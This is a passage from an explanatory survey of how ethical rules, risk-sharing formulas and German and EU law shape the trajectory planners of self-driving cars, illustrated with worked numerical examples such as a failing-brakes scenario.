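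A rulebook also doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher rule that x breaks less. This is lexicographic order when the rules form a single line from top to bottom, but otherwise some outcomes can't be compared. Suppose one path around a parked vehicle stays in lane but passes too close, and another keeps its distance but crosses the lane boundary. If neither the clearance rule nor the lane-keeping rule outranks the other, the rulebook doesn't order the two paths. Developers have to add priorities until the planner can rank all outcomes. In nuTonomy's experiments with a Renault Zoe research car, the path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first and passed close to the vehicle when lane-keeping did.

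Another experiment tested an unavoidable collision. The researchers fed the planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, approaching at 1 m/s. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at up to 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

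The second ranking accepts a faster impact to avoid being at fault, and because the order is lexicographic, no increase in impact speed could reverse the choice. That is hard to defend if the faster impact would kill someone and the slower one would not. Censi and colleagues think public debate and national regulation, rather than engineers, should settle such priorities. nuTonomy's own code had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in a dozen priority groups.

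Small differences cause trouble in any lexicographic order, because even a tiny difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. In the table, B would still beat A if B's violation of the lower rule were two million instead of two. If the top rule minimised the probability of hitting a pedestrian, a car would brake hard in heavy traffic to reduce that probability from ten in a billion to nine. Two trajectories seldom carry exactly the same risk, so the lower rules would hardly ever affect the choice unless designers ignored differences below a certain size.

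### Absolute rules when outcomes are uncertain

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a related problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Absolutist theories, the strictest kind of deontology, allow no exceptions to a prohibition such as the one on killing an innocent person. But people often don't know whether an act will kill someone, and a car's software often can't predict it either. A ban on any risk of killing would forbid driving, but a ban that applied only when a death was certain would almost never apply.

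If a rule bans any act with more than a 0.01 chance of killing someone, what it permits depends on how one divides driving into acts. Suppose a car makes two manoeuvres, each with an independent risk of exactly 0.01. The rule permits both when they count as separate acts. But the chance that at least one of them kills someone is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so the rule forbids the pair if it counts as a single act. Driving has no natural division into acts when the planner revises the car's path many times a second.

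The problem grows with the size of the fleet. Waymo provides roughly 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. If designers allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a death per ride, and every ride carried that full risk, about 19 people a year would die without any car breaking the rule.

An absolutist can answer that the prohibition protects individuals. If the two manoeuvres endanger different pedestrians, neither faces a risk above 0.01, and nobody bears the combined risk of 0.0199. This answer works less well if the car endangers the same pedestrian twice, because the rule would then have to cap each person's total risk, and the car would have to track how much risk each stranger had already faced.

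Designers could instead apply the limit to a whole trip or a year of driving, which suits their role because they choose a policy for a fleet rather than a single act. But once a car had reached the limit, it would have to avoid a manoeuvre that is normally permitted, for reasons unrelated to the people in front of it. An absolutist might also accept that two acts can each be permissible when the combination is not. That position is consistent, but it doesn't settle what the car should do after the first manoeuvre.

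A more promising defence forbids a type of plan instead of a level of risk. The car may not plan a path along an occupied pavement, whatever the expected outcome. Ordinary driving doesn't break this rule, even though it carries some risk to pedestrians. But the car still can't be certain whether a pavement is occupied. Suppose that in the failing-brakes example the sensors indicate only a 0.02 chance that the bystander is there. Mounting the pavement would then mean 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 expected deaths, against 0.30 for steering right. If the ban applied at any chance above zero, the car would have to steer towards a cyclist to avoid a pavement that is almost certainly empty. The ban therefore needs a minimum probability of occupation, which is another threshold. Designers can reasonably choose one, but they have to justify it by comparing the error of treating an empty pavement as occupied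 with the error of treating an occupied one as empty. An absolute rule was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

### Traffic law as a constraint or a cost

Gerdes and Thornton considered a fourth rule, that a car must obey traffic law unless this conflicts with the three collision rules. They came to favour having the optimiser weigh traffic law against other goals, because drivers don't treat the law as absolute. They roll through stop signs, slightly exceed the speed limit and cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely. Google also programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer.

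*Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) examines two cases, speeding and mounting the kerb. It draws on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, whose 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, charities and private individuals.

Opponents of any speeding argued that a tolerance would become the real limit, and that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Supporters of some speeding wanted narrow exceptions, such as finishing an overtaking manoeuvre before an oncoming car arrives, and some would have limited these to 5 or 10 seconds. Nobody wanted cars to go much faster than the limit. A majority accepted mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third to keep traffic moving.

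Some traffic laws are easier to write as constraints than others. In the United Kingdom, exceeding the speed limit is an offence whatever the driver intended, so engineers could write the limit directly as a constraint. But the law against driving on a footpath excuses a driver who did so to save a life. Careless driving means falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, which gives a planner no number to check. A car also records every small breach that a human driver would get away with.

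Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the justified exceptions to traffic law in advance. They want legislators to consult the public and then set an ethical goal function that determines when breaking a rule reduces risk. Gros and colleagues later tried this approach. Ranking traffic law below human safety would prevent the problem with their weights while still letting the car cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone.

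*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter approach for cases where every action leads to a collision. The car must still obey the traffic code, and it may not endanger people not involved in the situation, for instance by driving onto the pavement. Evans and colleagues regard the traffic code as the accepted way of settling conflicting claims on the road. If a car abandons it in an emergency, whoever suffers as a result can reasonably call the decision unfair. This argument is strong for rules that determine who must give way, but much weaker for a solid line beside an empty lane, since crossing it takes nothing from anyone.

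### Rules around learned policies and existing planners

The rules so far apply to planners that compare explicit trajectories. A car that learns to drive by trial and error has a policy instead, which maps each situation to an action. Constrained reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, limits what such a policy may do:

maximise R(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected total reward, D(π) is its expected total cost and η is the limit on that cost. During training, the program treats the constraint as a penalty with weight λ. It maximises R(π) − λ · (D(π) − η) and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit.

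Li and Okhrin used this method in a system called EthicAR. The reward covers progress, speed, smoothness and avoiding crashes. The cost covers the average risk to road users, the inequality between their risks and the worst possible harm. The policy chooses a target speed and position in the lane, and conventional controllers carry them out. Because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, the training program replays the most informative ones more often. Li and Okhrin trained the system in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table shows average risk, meaning collision probability multiplied by harm, with a cost limit of 0.6 for the two constrained versions.

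| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on the car's own risk only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the version that had no ethical cost, and the car's own risk fell too. The reduction depended on the replay of dangerous moments as well as the constraint. With the same limit but no replay, the risk to others was 0.165, slightly worse than with the fixed penalty. Li and Okhrin also assumed perfect perception. They calculated risk during training from the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with random noise added, but a car on the road could not know those paths in advance.

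The limit also differs from a hard constraint because it applies to the expected total over many situations. A policy can therefore satisfy it and still occasionally take a very dangerous action, if it is cautious the rest of the time. This is the trip-wide allowance from the discussion of absolute rules. A ban on driving onto an occupied pavement would need a separate check on each action before the car carries it out.

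Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) added a check of this general kind in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*. They tested it on a conventional planner, but it could assess trajectories from any planner, including a learned one. The check scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. Each score stays at 1 within set limits and falls exponentially beyond them. For example, the cyclist's score falls when the car is within 8 m, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the car plans again.

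In the single scenario they simulated, a car came up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Without the supervisor, it followed the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then lowered the penalty for entering the opposite lane, and the car overtook and arrived after 18 seconds.

Here the supervisor loosened a rule because the driver had waited too long. With the constant Suryana and colleagues chose, the policymaker's score would not fall below 0.7 until the car was about 1.8 m over the centre line. They acknowledge that the supervisor detects conflicts between values but doesn't resolve them. Li and Okhrin tested a similar scene on a road with dense oncoming traffic, which justifies waiting, and praised EthicAR for staying behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues say their own thresholds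 don't capture when it is safe to pass oncoming vehicles.

### Can a moral theory become an algorithm?

Evans and colleagues object to translating moral theories into code at all. They argue that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and can't compute values such as dignity. Human moral judgement depends on history, education and a grasp of context that no set of numbers can capture. On their view, programming a car to minimise expected harm doesn't make it a utilitarian, nor does a constraint against hitting pedestrians make it a Kantian.

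Designers can limit what a car may do without settling the dispute over whether machines can understand anything. Evans and colleagues make this point with an imaginary coffee machine that serves young men and never old women. The machine has no opinion about women, but its behaviour is discriminatory and its makers ought to change it. Evans and colleagues want cars to do as little harm as possible rather than to reason morally.

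Evans and colleagues' own proposal, Ethical Valence Theory, is itself an algorithm. Every road user has a claim to safety, whose strength depends on how badly a collision would injure them. The measure of harm is the change in a person's velocity multiplied by a constant for their vulnerability. A weight called a valence adjusts the claim according to what the public finds acceptable. The valence may depend on the type of road user or even on age, a criterion that German guidelines reject. A decision rule then settles conflicts between claims, for example by protecting whoever has the highest valence unless this would put the passenger at severe risk.

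The objection counts against assuming that a formula contains the moral reason behind it, but not against using formulas. The ban on driving onto an occupied pavement rests on the idea that bystanders should not suffer for a danger they had no part in. The same idea would protect someone sitting outside a café beside the road, but a constraint written for pavements would not, unless a designer had thought of that case. Similarly, Suryana and colleagues' supervisor measures a cyclist's comfort by a distance and a time. Engineers can test those numbers against studies of cyclists and correct them, but the score will stay at 1 even if something else the car does frightens the cyclist.

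## What the law forbids a car to weigh

Designers can choose most of the rules described so far, but others come from the law, and authorities can refuse to approve a car that breaks them. The most specific legal rules are German and European. They clearly restrict what the software may consider about the people in the car's path, but it is much less clear whether they forbid counting those people.

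### The German guidelines

In June 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which Germany's transport minister had appointed, published 20 rules as guidance. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 deals with unavoidable accidents:

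- Software may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating a traffic risk may not sacrifice people who are not.

The ban on personal distinctions and the ban on offsetting affect different parts of the harm formula, H = Σ p(k) · s(k). Software that gives an 8-year-old and an 80-year-old the same weight still adds up the harm to everyone at risk, so two people count for twice as much as one. A ban on counting lives would forbid this addition, and the software could then compare only the risks to individuals. In the failing-brakes example, with the pavement ruled out, the car would stay in its lane because each pedestrian there faces a 0.25 chance of death, which is lower than the risk either cyclist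 would face.

The Ethics Commission appears to forbid counting victims and then to allow it. It explains that programmers who try to keep the number of victims low don't yet know who the victims will be. If the software reduces everyone's risk equally, it benefits even the people it later sacrifices. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

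Equal reduction is hard to achieve. Suppose that brakes only ever fail with two pedestrians ahead and one cyclist to the side, and that whoever the car hits dies. Compared with a car that always continues straight, software that hits the fewest people cuts the chance of death in such an incident from two in three to one in three for someone equally likely to be any of the three. Someone who always cycles goes from no risk to certain death. Even this cyclist may be safer overall among automated cars than among human drivers, and a manufacturer could argue that this is the right comparison, but it would not show that everyone benefits equally.

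The commission thought it reasonable to choose the fewest deaths when several lives are already in imminent danger, though its members could not agree on every point and recommended further study. It did not conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Whether people are already in danger matters in the failing-brakes example, where the pedestrians are in the car's path and the cyclists are safe until it turns. If the road forked instead, with two pedestrians on one branch and a cyclist on the other, all three would be in danger from the start, and the case for choosing the cyclist's branch would be stronger.

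Rule 9, which protects uninvolved people, supports the hard constraint against driving onto an occupied pavement. The rule is harder to apply on the road because it doesn't define involvement. If everyone in traffic is involved, the rule gives cyclists no special protection. If only people in motor vehicles are involved, every option in the example endangers someone uninvolved, and the car cannot obey the rule.

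### What the aviation judgment settles

Much of the Ethics Commission's caution reflects a case about hijacked aircraft. Germany's Aviation Security Act allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use to kill people. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006), the Federal Constitutional Court held this incompatible with the right to life and human dignity "insofar as innocent people on board the aircraft would be affected". According to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the federal government also lacked the power to pass such a law.

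Under the judgment, the German state may not authorise deliberately killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The ruling is especially strict because the passengers would probably have died anyway. A cyclist beside a car with failing brakes is in no danger until the car turns, so the case for protecting the cyclist seems even stronger.

But the court was not ruling on software that distributes risk. In the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a member of the Ethics Commission argues that the plane carried real people whom the authorities could identify, whereas programmers write general software without knowing the victims. This is less convincing than it sounds, because parliament also wrote the Aviation Security Act as a general rule, without knowing which passengers it might affect. A defender could reply that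 soldiers would later have fired at a particular plane, while no human makes a later decision in a self-driving car, but the car's software does make one, with particular people in front of its sensors.

A better distinction is whether death is intended. The legal scholar Lepsius summarises the judgment as a ruling against deliberately causing the deaths of innocent people. Steering right exposes a cyclist to a 0.30 chance of death, but the manoeuvre would work just as well if the cyclist escaped. Shooting down a full passenger plane is practically certain to kill everyone on board. It is unclear whether a court would accept this distinction for a car.

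### The statute and the EU regulation

Germany wrote part of the guidelines into section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909). The section requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale").

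The number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it, so the wording leaves open whether a car may count people. The German government's explanation of its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), gives age, sex and physical or mental constitution as examples of such characteristics. Its discussion of section 1e does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims. This omission could be read as permission to count, especially since the statute requires harm reduction. On a stricter reading, it changes nothing, because the same explanation says that any rule for dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life, and an ordinary statute cannot override the constitution.

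*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles across the EU. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or as self-parking cars. When the system cannot avoid a risk to one human life or another, it "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The next clause forbids manufacturers to rank people outside the vehicle below those inside it, so a cost function that gave most of its weight to the occupants would not comply. The regulation requires the system to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, but it contains no rule on counting lives.

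| Text | Personal characteristics | Number of lives | Bystanders and people outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission | Forbids distinctions | Forbids offsetting, but may allow general programming to reduce injuries | Forbids sacrificing uninvolved people |
| Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Forbids weighting when lives are unavoidably at risk | No explicit rule | Car must refuse a remote supervisor's manoeuvre that would endanger them |
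| EU regulation | Forbids weighting when lives are unavoidably at risk | No explicit rule | May not rank below occupants |
| 2006 judgment | Not at issue | Forbids authorising the shooting down of innocent passengers to save others | Not at issue |

The guidelines and the regulation could conflict over how a car treats its own passengers. The Ethics Commission rejects any duty for car users to sacrifice their lives for others. A car that counted everyone equally would hit the tunnel wall to spare five pedestrians. The EU regulation allows that design, as long as it ignores who the people are.

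The rules on weighting have changed little since. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking and aligned several definitions with the rules that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe is developing, but left the ban on weighting unchanged. The German parliament has kept amending the Road Traffic Act, most recently on 12 May 2026, according to the consolidated *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz. The wording of section 1e given above is from the November 2023 version.

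Other countries have concentrated on overall safety and responsibility. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car could meet that standard and still favour the young over the old in the rare cases when it had to choose between them. Italy's government approved a draft traffic code on 13 October 2026 that defines automated vehicles and makes a human "controller" responsible for them, even while the car drives itself. *Se il volante passa all'intelligenza artificiale chi decide cosa è giusto?*, a column in the Italian newspaper Giornale di Brescia, objects that deciding who is responsible for an accident does not settle who may choose the car's principles beforehand.

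### Which inputs the planner may use

A ban on weighting people by personal characteristics would clearly rule out explicit weights such as the stage-of-life weights that Gros and colleagues fitted. These characteristics can also enter through the severity estimate, s(k), if the injury model uses age or sex. The safest way to comply is to limit the inputs to the harm calculation. It could use each person's position and movement, the expected impact speed and a broad category such as pedestrian, cyclist or car occupant. Designers would withhold age, sex, height, build, gait, clothing, mobility aids and camera images.

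A self-driving car cannot ignore all information about people's age or disability. The EU regulation names wheelchair users among the road users that the system must detect and respond to, and a careful car slows down near children because they may run into the road. The ban applies only when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, so the car can use this information for perception and ordinary driving, but not to make the final choice between people.

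A characteristic that designers withhold from a car's software can still affect its choices through other data. Suppose the software learns the risk of death from crash data that include walking speed but not age. In this invented example, an impact kills 60% of people over 75 and 30% of everyone else. If 80% of slow walkers and 5% of other pedestrians are over 75, the software learns a risk of 54% for slow walkers and about 32% for the others. If the car must hit one of the two and the collision probabilities are equal, it steers towards the faster walker, who is more likely to be younger.

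That result protects older people, but the ban covers weighting in either direction, and a formula based on years of life lost could use the same cue against them. Withholding walking speed from the injury model would solve this particular problem. A neural network that processes camera images is harder to control, because its internal features may encode body size and gait with no labelled variable for an engineer to delete.

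Engineers could test for such effects in simulation by replacing one pedestrian with another of a different age or build, keeping position and movement the same, and checking whether the car's choice changes. The test would miss proxies in the movement itself, such as walking speed, though it is unclear whether the law should forbid all of these. Someone who walks slowly is less able to jump aside, so the collision probability, p(k), is higher. Using walking speed to predict where a person will be seems compatible with the ban, but using it to infer how fragile they are comes much closer to breaking it.

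The regulation also includes a clause that the vulnerability of road users "should be taken into account". This is consistent with the ban on weighting personal characteristics if vulnerability means the lack of a car body around someone, and personal characteristics means traits such as age. On that reading, the car may treat cyclists as more vulnerable than drivers but may not treat a frail cyclist as more vulnerable than a fit one. A helmet is equipment, so the ban may not cover it. A wheelchair is both a means of travel and a sign of physical constitution, and the wording doesn't settle how the software should treat it.

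### Whether the law allows a random draw

When a car may consider fewer factors, more of its options tie, but none of these texts contains a rule on breaking ties at random. A random choice therefore has to satisfy rules written for other purposes. It easily complies with the ban on weighting because it uses no information about the people involved.

The duty to reduce harm is a greater obstacle. On a strict reading, the EU regulation requires software to minimise risk, and choosing randomly between the two cyclists fails to do so because it adds 0.005 expected deaths. A more lenient reading would allow the random choice because no car can estimate harm to within 0.01. That reading is plausible if the tolerance for treating options as tied stays within the error of the estimates. The problem does not arise when the options are exactly tied.

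Opponents could also object that a lottery over lives violates human dignity. The Ethics Commission explains the aviation judgment on the grounds that the state would have turned innocent people into mere instruments for saving others. Choosing by chance between two people who are both already in danger does not obviously treat either as an instrument. But in the failing-brakes example, neither cyclist is in danger until the car leaves its lane. The draw settles only which cyclist bears the risk, so endangering either one still needs a separate justification.

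German criminal law distinguishes between acting unlawfully and being personally to blame. According to the commission, a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame. A court can consider that the driver had only a second to react. Programmers decide months in advance, so they would find it harder to claim the same excuse, whether or not the car chooses at random.

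Conflicting duties might justify a choice rather than excuse it. On the prevailing view in German criminal law, someone who owes two people the same duty of rescue but can save only one does nothing wrong by saving either. Drawing lots would be an acceptable way to choose. But a car endangers people rather than merely failing to rescue them, so the comparison holds only if the same rule applies to conflicting duties not to harm.

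Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair that applies the philosopher Philippa Foot's work to this problem. Foot argued that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. The driver of a runaway trolley will break a duty not to harm whichever track they take, so they may choose the lesser harm. If a self-driving car is like that driver, it may steer towards fewer people, and choosing at random between equal harms seems permissible too. If it is more like a bystander who diverts the trolley towards someone who was safe, Foot's principle forbids the diversion, and choosing the victim at random doesn't make it permissible. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson at first defended the bystander's right to divert the trolley, but abandoned that position in 2008.

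Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default rather than swerve, which would leave little room for random choice. The EU regulation, however, lists both braking and evasive steering as suitable emergency responses.

None of these readings makes a draw compulsory. Software that always steered right in a tie would also ignore age and sex, so a legal duty to randomise would have to come from some broader principle of equal treatment. A manufacturer that used a draw would still have to defend it after a death. The Ethics Commission compares automated cars to airbags and says that a death one causes remains a wrong, but that the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk. To show that the options were tied, the manufacturer would need a record of their scores and of the draw. The Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store data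 such as speed, position and acceleration after accidents and unplanned swerves, but its list does not include the options the planner rejected or the result of a draw.

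## Sharing risk fairly among road users

Software can ignore everyone's age and sex and still put most of the danger on one person. The bans on weighting personal characteristics do little to prevent this, because they restrict what information a car may use rather than how it may divide risk. Engineers and philosophers have proposed several ways to divide risk more fairly, and one of the most detailed is a trajectory planner from the Technical University of Munich.

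### The Munich planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that estimates the risk to each road user separately. A journal version followed in 2023. Each planning cycle has four steps:

1. Generate many candidate trajectories and calculate the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. Sort the trajectories into four validity levels. A trajectory drops to a lower level if it exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, R_max.
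3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory at the highest level available.
4. Follow the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step, then start again.

Risk is again collision probability, p, multiplied by harm, H. To estimate p, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they might stray from it. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the probability of a serious injury. It depends on how much the collision changes the velocity of the person or vehicle:

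Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of the two road users, A and B, and α is the collision angle. The coefficients come from US crash data, and c_area depends on the area of impact. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while moving 10 m/s faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s.

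A person's risk from a whole trajectory, R, is the highest value of p · H at any moment along it. The planner then combines four terms:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

- J_B is the average risk to all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- J_M is the greatest harm that any possible collision would cause, however improbable it is, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
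- J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger. It adds up r · R for each person, where r is their degree of responsibility, from 0 to just below 1.

If at least one trajectory is fully valid, the planner adds costs for comfort and progress. Otherwise it considers only J_risk.

The table applies these terms to the failing-brakes example. It counts the five people outside the car and assumes that half of all impacts are fatal, that nobody is responsible, and that γ and all the weights equal 1.

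| Option | Average risk | Inequality | Greatest harm | J_risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.5 | 0.750 |
| Steer left | 0.062 | 0.124 | 0.5 | 0.686 |
| Steer right | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.5 | 0.680 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.5 | 0.620 |

The planner would mount the pavement, or steer right if a separate rule excluded the pavement. An optimiser that minimised total harm would do the same. The term for the greatest harm makes no difference because every impact is equally dangerous. The equality term penalises staying in lane because that option endangers two people and leaves three safe, even though nobody would face a risk above 0.25.

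With equal weights for average risk and equality, the equality term can lead the car to choose an option that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose the car chooses the option with the lowest total, and two people face risks of 0.30 and 0.10. The average and the difference are both 0.20, so the total is 0.40. If both people faced 0.30, the average would rise to 0.30 but the difference would fall to zero, so the total would fall to 0.30. Philosophers call this levelling down. Designers could prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

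Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. For each planner, they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other people's risks were clearly lower, especially those of pedestrians and cyclists.

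The simulated injuries are weaker evidence. Total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of accidents. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They also didn't test average risk on its own, so the results don't show whether the equality and worst-off terms added anything.

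The Technical University of Munich announced in *Autonomous driving* that road tests would follow. Geisslinger developed the work into a doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Li and Okhrin's EthicAR later put a limit on a similar set of terms.

### Risk from other people's point of view

A February 2026 study, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticises the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. The same encounter can carry different risks for the two sides. A cyclist suffers more than a car's occupants if they collide, and a driver with the self-driving car in their blind spot is less certain about what it will do next. The criticism is fair about uncertainty but overstated about severity, because the Munich formula for Δv already assigns more harm to the lighter party.

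The study tested whether a car that minimises its own risk also minimises everyone else's. For each possible collision, the software estimated one risk from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. It then planned with one of three costs:

- The egoistic cost, J_e, averages the risks from the car's perspective.
- The altruistic cost, J_a, averages the risks from the others' perspectives.
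- The collective cost is (J_e + J_a) / 2.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran each one seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, assuming in turn that other road users were slightly, moderately and very uncertain about the car's movements.

The collective cost reduced other people's risk by up to 22.28% compared with the egoistic cost, but raised the car's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71%. The altruistic cost had the worst overall results because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did.

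Taking other perspectives into account did not always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, but slowed down and took a larger gap when they couldn't. At the T-junctions, it travelled an average of 51.7 to 52.0 m with the collective cost, compared with 52.3 m with the egoistic cost.

These results depend on uncertainty levels that the researchers assigned by hand, since models of what other road users expect are still at an early stage. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, whereas real drivers might brake or move over. The study measured risk with the same formulas that the planner minimised, so some reduction was to be expected. Because the collective cost is an average, a planner using it could still increase one person's risk if enough others benefited.

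### Protecting the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben gives priority to the worst-off person instead of the average. He builds on John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be. Rawls answered that they would choose maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's proposal, gives an example. If a car brakes, it will hit four pedestrians, each with a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 0.01 chance. In either case, anyone spared by the collision has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin, the car should brake, because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if it brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. Braking raises that lowest chance by four percentage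 points but increases expected deaths from 1.03 to 3.81.

In the failing-brakes example, with the pavement excluded, maximin keeps the car in its lane, as a ban on counting lives would. Compared with steering right, which minimises expected deaths, staying in the lane lowers the highest individual risk from 0.30 to 0.25 but raises expected deaths from 0.30 to 0.50. Maximin would still keep the car in its lane if there were ten pedestrians there, each facing a 0.25 risk, even though expected deaths would be 2.5.

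A defender of maximin can say that nobody faces a risk of 0.50 or 2.5. Each pedestrian has a weaker complaint than the cyclist would have, and adding their complaints together doesn't make any of them stronger. This is a serious reason not to let many small harms outweigh one death, but it is much less convincing here, where the risks are of the same kind and nearly the same size.

*Ethics for Robots* (Leben, 2019) gives the number of people harmed a small role. An earlier version of its algorithm removed all the equally bad worst outcomes before comparing the rest, so if one option killed one person for certain and the other killed five, it chose at random. The revised version, leximin, removes only one worst outcome from each option at a time, so it saves the five. Leben changed the rule because the earlier one was indifferent between payoffs of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), although the first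 is better for one person and worse for nobody. Leximin chooses at random only if both options have the same set of outcomes, distributed among different people.

But under leximin, the number of people at risk matters only when the worst outcomes are exactly equal. If the risk to each pedestrian in the failing-brakes example rose to 0.30, the car would steer right to spare the second pedestrian. At 0.299 it would stay in its lane and endanger both. A car's estimates of harm are far too rough for a difference of 0.001 to decide whether a second person is endangered.

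The philosopher Geoff Keeling rejects Leben's algorithm for other reasons. Rawls applied maximin to primary goods, which are things people need whatever else they want. Survival is a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is one. If it isn't, the people behind the veil are choosing between gambles. Keeling also appeals to a standard assumption of decision theory, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth accepting for a better prospect. Maximin rules out such trade-offs.

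The veil of ignorance itself may favour minimising total risk. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people outside the car would face a 0.10 risk of death if it stayed in its lane and a 0.06 risk if it steered right, so self-interest would favour steering right. Leben replies that people behind the veil can't make this calculation because they don't know how many others there are or how the goods are distributed. But an equal chance of being anyone already keeps people from favouring themselves, so this further ignorance is unnecessary, and the car has counted the people in front of it.

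### Claims of different strength

Ethical Valence Theory also compares individuals rather than totals, using the strength of their claims to safety and their valences, the priority that the public would give them. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe two "moral profiles" for conflicts between a car's passengers and people outside it:

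- Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence, unless this puts the passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the passengers, unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

A risk is severe if the change in velocity exceeds a threshold, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s for car occupants in a frontal collision. For car occupants, the thresholds correspond to about a 10% chance of serious injury.

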